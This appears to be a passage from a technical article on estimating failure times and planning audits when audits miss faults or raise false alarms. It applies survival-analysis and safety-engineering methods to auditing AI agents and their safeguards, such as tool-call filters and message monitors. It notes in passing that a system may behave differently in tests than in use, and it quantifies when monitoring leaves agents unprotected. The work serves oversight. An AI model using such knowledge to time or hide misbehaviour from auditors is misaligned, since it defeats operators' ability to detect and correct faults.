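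An analyst who knows the sensitivity can calculate how many failures occurred from how many were detected. Dividing the 10.8 detected by 0.6 gives 18 failures in the first quarter, of which 7.2 remain undetected. Dividing the 11.5 detected at month 6 by 0.6 gives 19.2, and subtracting the 7.2 missed earlier leaves 12 new failures.

### The likelihood with both kinds of error

Deng, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Semiparametric Analysis of Interval-Censored Data Subject to Inaccurate Diagnoses*, use a likelihood that covers false alarms as well. Let the audits take place at t₁ to tₘ, with t₀ = 0 and tₘ₊₁ = ∞. Leaving out their model of deaths, each unit contributes

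∑ [S(tₗ) − S(tₗ₊₁)] × Aₗ × Bₗ

where the sum runs over l from 0 to m, so it includes every period in which the failure could have begun. Aₗ is the probability of the results up to audit l, when the unit had not yet failed. It has a factor of q for each clean result and 1 − q for each false alarm. Bₗ is the probability of the later results, with a factor of p for each detection and 1 − p for each miss.

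If p and q are both 1, only the usual term, S(L) − S(R), is left. The survival curve S can come from a Weibull model or a neural network, so this likelihood can replace the ordinary one in either.

The formula has three main conditions. Censoring must be independent, as for the ordinary likelihood. Audit results must be independent of each other given the system's true status. And p + q must not equal 1, because audits would then report failures equally often in failed and clean systems, and so give no information.

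Deng and colleagues tested their method on simulated groups of 500 people with six planned visits each. In one setting, the sensitivity was 0.9, the specificity was 0.6, and half of the people who died had an autopsy that showed their true status. The method estimated one covariate's coefficient at 0.51 on average, close to the true value of 0.5, while treating the first positive diagnosis as correct gave only 0.14. With a specificity of 0.6, a healthy person has a 78% chance of at least one false positive in three visits, so most of the recorded failures came too early or never happened.

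### False alarms distort comparisons more than misses

In *Semiparametric Time to Event Models in the Presence of Error-Prone, Self-Reported Outcomes*, Gu, Ma and Balasubramanian (2015) used the same kind of likelihood and measured the two errors separately. They simulated 1,000 people who reported each year for eight years whether they had a disease. About 10% of the unexposed group developed it, and follow-up stopped at the first positive report. The table gives the bias in the exposure coefficient.

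| Sensitivity | Specificity | Bias if the analyst ignores errors | Bias if the analyst models them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | +0.1% | +0.3% |
| 0.61 | 0.995 | −16.4% | +1.4% |
| 1 | 0.75 | −90.2% | −6.7% |

Misses hide a similar share of failures in both groups, so they hardly change the comparison between them, though they distort the level and shape of each curve. False alarms add spurious failures at the same rate to both groups, which makes the groups look more alike. When real failures are rare, the spurious ones can outnumber them. Modelling the errors cannot restore the lost information. In the last row, the corrected estimate had a standard error of 0.82 for a coefficient of 1.

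Gu and colleagues then studied whether statins raise the risk of diabetes, using annual reports from 152,830 women in the Women's Health Initiative, an American study. Blood tests and medication records for a subset of 5,485 women suggested that the reports had a sensitivity of 0.61 and a specificity of 0.995. About 4% of the women who said at the start that they had no diabetes already had it. Correcting for missed cases, false reports and diabetes already present at the start raised the hazard ratio from 1.48 in an ordinary Cox model to 1.88.

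That result depends heavily on the specificity. The hazard ratio would be 2.05 at a specificity of 0.993 and 1.73 at 0.997, while changing the sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.70 only moves it from 1.93 to 1.86. Even at a specificity of 0.995, about 6% of women without diabetes would wrongly report it at least once over 12 annual reports, compared with only 10.4% of all the women who reported it.

Taking the specificity from another study can therefore be risky. Deng and colleagues applied their method to 759 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, using a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.55 from earlier research. With a specificity of 0.55, at least 45% of diagnoses should be positive, even if nobody has the disease. Only 11.7% were, so the specificity in this study must have been about 0.88 or more, and their estimates of the risk factors should be treated with caution.

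AI auditors can often catch false alarms by checking the agent's logs or memory before recording a failure. They rarely recheck clean results, so sensitivity is probably harder to measure than the false-alarm rate.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Gu and colleagues explain when auditors can estimate a test's error rates from the audit results themselves. If auditors keep testing on a fixed schedule after a positive result, they can use contradictory sequences such as failed, clean, failed to estimate how often the test is wrong. If they stop at the first positive result, they cannot estimate p and q together with the survival curve.

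If successive audits of the 100 systems find 10.8, 11.5, 10.0 and 8.2 failures, the results fit perfect audits with a slightly rising hazard exactly as well as audits with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a falling hazard. Operators usually repair a failed system at once, so it will often be impossible to tell from their records which explanation is right.

One solution is to examine some systems much more thoroughly. Deng and colleagues treat an autopsy as an extra, error-free test, and assume doctors perform it on a random sample of people who die. An operator could likewise fully examine a random sample of retired agents, including those that passed every audit.

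Auditors could also plant known faults in test copies and count how many the ordinary audit finds. If it finds 60 of 100, the estimated sensitivity is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.70. This estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than those that arise in use. A system may also behave differently in tests than in use, so the measured sensitivity can overstate the real one.

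### Faults that rarely show themselves

Some faults last but affect only a few interactions. For example, an update might make a chatbot reveal private data in one of every 10,000 conversations. The failure time is the date of the update, when the fault arises, but an audit finds the fault only if a test conversation triggers it.

If each test triggers the fault independently with probability r, the sensitivity of an audit with n tests is

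p = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−rn)

With r = 1/10,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has a 9.5% chance of finding the fault, and an audit of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 conversations. If the chatbot has 1,000 real conversations a day, the smaller audit covers as many conversations as one day of use.

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* applies the same model, in which every demand has the same chance of failure however many came before, to software that must work on demand. For an audit, this requires the test conversations to resemble real ones. Suppose the fault occurs in 1% of conversations about refunds, which make up 1% of all conversations. A thousand random tests would find it only 9.5% of the time, while a thousand tests about refunds would almost certainly find it. A test suite of any size would miss it if none of the tests were about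 refunds.

### Repeating the same test suite

If three audits each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and their misses are independent, at least one of them finds a given fault with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The probability stays at 60% if the auditors run the same suite three times and it always detects the same 60% of faults and never the rest.

Tests of safety equipment in chemical plants can also miss failures. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016), in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*, group hidden failures by the test that can reveal them. A quick check, such as moving a valve partway, finds some, and a regular test every one to three years finds more. The rest remain hidden until a complete overhaul or replacement, typically after 15 to 20 years.

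If all four audits of the 100 systems used the suite that misses the same 40% of faults, 25% of the systems that passed every audit would have failed already, compared with 9% when misses are independent. The likelihood above would also misdate the failures that the suite does find. After results of clean, clean and failed, it would assign a 36% probability to the fault having begun in the first six months, although this suite would have detected the fault at the first audit after it began.

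Most suites fall between these extremes. Random sampling from the model can make the same prompt succeed on one day and fail on another, so repeating an audit helps a little. Auditors can make misses more independent by using new prompts, different tools and different people for each audit.

### Failures that come and go

In the survival models from the earlier sections, a system is either clean or failed, and it stays failed unless it is repaired. If a fault can disappear by itself, a clean audit after a failed one has three possible explanations: the first result was a false alarm, the second audit missed the fault, or the fault was not active that day. A two-state model allows only the first two, which are both audit errors.

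A model can separate them better if it has three states: no fault, an active fault, and a dormant fault that will return. Gu and colleagues mention hidden Markov models, which estimate how a system moves between states that imperfect tests reveal only indirectly. If faults can also disappear for good, the model needs to allow a return to the no-fault state.

When a fault comes and goes, a second audit adds more if it isn't run too soon after the first. Suppose dormant periods last 1.7 months on average and active periods 2.5 months, with random lengths, and an audit finds the fault only when it is active. A single audit then has a sensitivity of 0.6. If it misses the fault, a second audit a week later will also miss it with probability 88%, because the fault is usually still dormant. If the second audit is run three months later instead, that probability falls to 43%.

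Sensitivity can also change as a fault gets worse. *Imperfect inspection of a system with unrevealed failure* (Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade, 2019) models an isolation valve that can be good, defective or failed. A defective valve still works but leaks a little, so an inspector is more likely to miss a defect than a failure. A false memory entry that an agent has not yet acted on might be similarly hard to notice. A single value of p would then overstate the chance of catching a fault early.

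### How long failures stay hidden

Operators run audits to find and repair failures as well as to estimate when they began. If they audit every τ months, the average time from failure to detection has two parts.

1. The failure happens somewhere between two audits. If the hazard changes little over that time and λτ is small, the failure is about equally likely at any point, so the next audit is τ/2 away on average.
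2. Each miss adds another τ. With independent misses, it takes 1/p audits on average to detect the failure, of which 1/p − 1 are misses.

The average delay is therefore

τ/2 + τ(1/p − 1) = τ(1/p − 1/2)

With audits every three months, this is 1.5 months if p is 1 and 3.5 months if p is 0.6. *Maintenance scheduling of a protection system subject to imperfect inspection and replacement* (Berrade, Cavalcante and Scarf) also counts the inspections between a failure and its detection, but for schedules that can change with age and end in a planned replacement. For hazards that vary within the gap between audits, *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (2019) integrates the same waiting time, kτ − t for a failure at time t before audit k, over the possible failure dates.

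A related question is what share of its time a system spends in undetected failure. Engineers ask this about equipment such as emergency valves, whose failure nobody notices until an emergency or a test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average the probability of being failed over the time between two tests:

1 − (1/τ) ∫ S(t) dt

where the integral runs from 0 to τ. Each test must find any failure, and the system must be as good as new afterwards. With a constant hazard λ, this becomes

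1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

With λ = 0.05 per month and τ = 3, the result is 0.071, so an agent would spend about 7% of its time in undetected failure even with perfect quarterly audits and immediate repairs. The probability that the agent has failed rises from zero just after an audit to 14% just before the next one. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide to testing safety equipment, uses the approximation λτ/2, which gives 7.5%.

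If audits can miss failures, the share of time the agent spends in undetected failure is the average delay between failure and detection divided by the average time from one repair to the next. The agent works for an average of 1/λ, or 20 months, before it fails. With a sensitivity of 0.6, its failure then goes undetected for an average of about 3.5 months, so the share is 3.5/23.5, or about 15%.

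### More audits or better ones

The next table compares several audit programmes for this agent, again assuming independent misses.

| Gap between audits | Sensitivity | Average delay (months) | Time in undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1.5 | 7.1% |
| 3 months | 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.6% |
| 3 months | 0.6 | 3.5 | 15.0% |
| 1.5 months | 0.6 | 1.8 | 8.1% |
| 1 month | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.5% |

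Doubling the number of audits shortens the delay about as much as raising the sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.9. Which is better depends on the price. Suppose an audit costs c and a month of undetected failure costs D. As long as failures are fairly rare, the cost per month is approximately

c/τ + λDτ(1/p − 1/2)

Longer gaps reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

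τ = √(c / [λD(1/p − 1/2)])

If an audit costs $2,000, a month of undetected failure costs $20,000 and λ is 0.05, the best gap is 2 months with perfect audits and 1.3 months with a sensitivity of 0.6. The operator doesn't need to know the hazard precisely, because the best gap depends on its square root. If the true hazard is twice the estimate, the best gap is only 29% shorter.

At the best gap, the monthly cost is 2√(cλD(1/p − 1/2)), so the cheaper kind of audit overall is the one with the lower price multiplied by 1/p − 1/2. This factor is 1.17 for a sensitivity of 0.6 and 0.61 for 0.9, so an audit with a sensitivity of 0.9 is worth up to 1.9 times the price of one with a sensitivity of 0.6. If it costs three times as much, running the less sensitive audit more often is cheaper.

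That comparison changes when the cheap audit always misses the same faults. Suppose the test suite detects faults that arise at 0.03 per month, and only a full review by experts detects the others, which arise at 0.02 per month. With quarterly tests and a yearly review, an agent has an undetected fault of the first kind 4.4% of the time and one of the second kind 11% of the time. Running the suite twice as often lowers the 4.4% to 2.2%, while a second full review each year lowers the 11% to 5.8%.

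Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a similar fixed probability for defects that a test does not cover, and also account for the time equipment is out of service for testing and repair. Testing more often increases that time but does not help detect the uncovered defects. An AI operator could usually test a copy while the original stays in service, but this may miss faults in the original's memory.

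More frequent audits also produce more false alarms. With a specificity of 0.98, 8% of systems that have not failed get at least one false alarm in a year of quarterly audits, and 22% do with monthly audits. Berrade and colleagues studied a safety device on a machine that fills drink cartons, and compared two responses to an alarm. If engineers investigate first, a false alarm costs only money. If they replace the device at once, they may swap a good component for a badly installed one. An operator who rolls back an agent after every alarm takes a similar risk, and also cuts short the record of a system that had not failed.

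In *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante derive conditions under which inspections and replacements are so poor that a system would be better off without them. Cavalcante and colleagues found that planned replacement can partly make up for poor inspections because it removes even unnoticed faults. Regularly redeploying an agent with an empty memory could likewise remove undetected false memory entries, but it would not fix a flaw in the model itself.

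The main reason to audit more often is usually to detect failures sooner, since quarterly audits in the earlier example already kept nearly all the information about a constant hazard.

### Common or staggered dates

An operator with several systems or safeguards must also decide whether to audit them all on the same day. Suppose an agent has two safeguards that fail independently: a filter that blocks forbidden tool calls and a monitor that reads the agent's messages. Either can stop a harmful action, so the agent is unprotected only when both have failed.

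Let λ be the hazard of each safeguard, and assume that λτ is small and that the audits are perfect. If auditors check both on the same dates, each has failed with probability λt at time t after an audit. The average probability that both have failed is

(1/τ) ∫ (λt)² dt = λ²τ²/3

with the integral from 0 to τ. If auditors instead check the monitor halfway between checks of the filter, one safeguard is always τ/2 further from its last audit than the other. The pattern repeats every τ/2, so the average is

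(2/τ) ∫ λt × λ(t + τ/2) dt = 5λ²τ²/24

with the integral from 0 to τ/2. The 61508 Association writes these results as 4/3 and 5/6 of (λτ/2)², the square of the average for one safeguard. With a hazard of 0.05 and quarterly audits, staggering lowers the probability of having no protection from 0.75% to 0.47%, without any extra audits. Common dates are worse because both safeguards reach their least reliable point at the same time.

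For copies of one AI model, shared faults probably matter more than independent ones. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a system has three sensors and works as long as two of them do. Although only 10% of each sensor's failures affect all three, these shared failures account for 87% of the time the system is unavailable.

Staggered audits find shared faults sooner, because any copy can reveal them. An operator that checks each of its 12 copies every three months can check one about every week. A fault that arises in all 12 then goes undetected for about four days on average, instead of a month and a half if all the copies are checked on the same day. The 61508 Association recommends testing the other channels as soon as one fails, and calculates that this reduces the effect of common failures by a factor equal to the number of channels.

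With a sensitivity of 0.6, the average delay for the 12 copies rises from four days to about nine if misses are independent. But if the suite cannot detect the fault in one copy, it will probably miss it in the other 11 too, so auditors need to vary the tests as well as the dates. They should also label any extra audits that follow a detection as triggered.

Common dates still make it easier to compare systems under the same conditions, and an operator may want to check every copy straight after a major update. The 61508 Association considers it very unusual for plants to test the sensors of a safety function in rotation, though software copies are easier to test separately.
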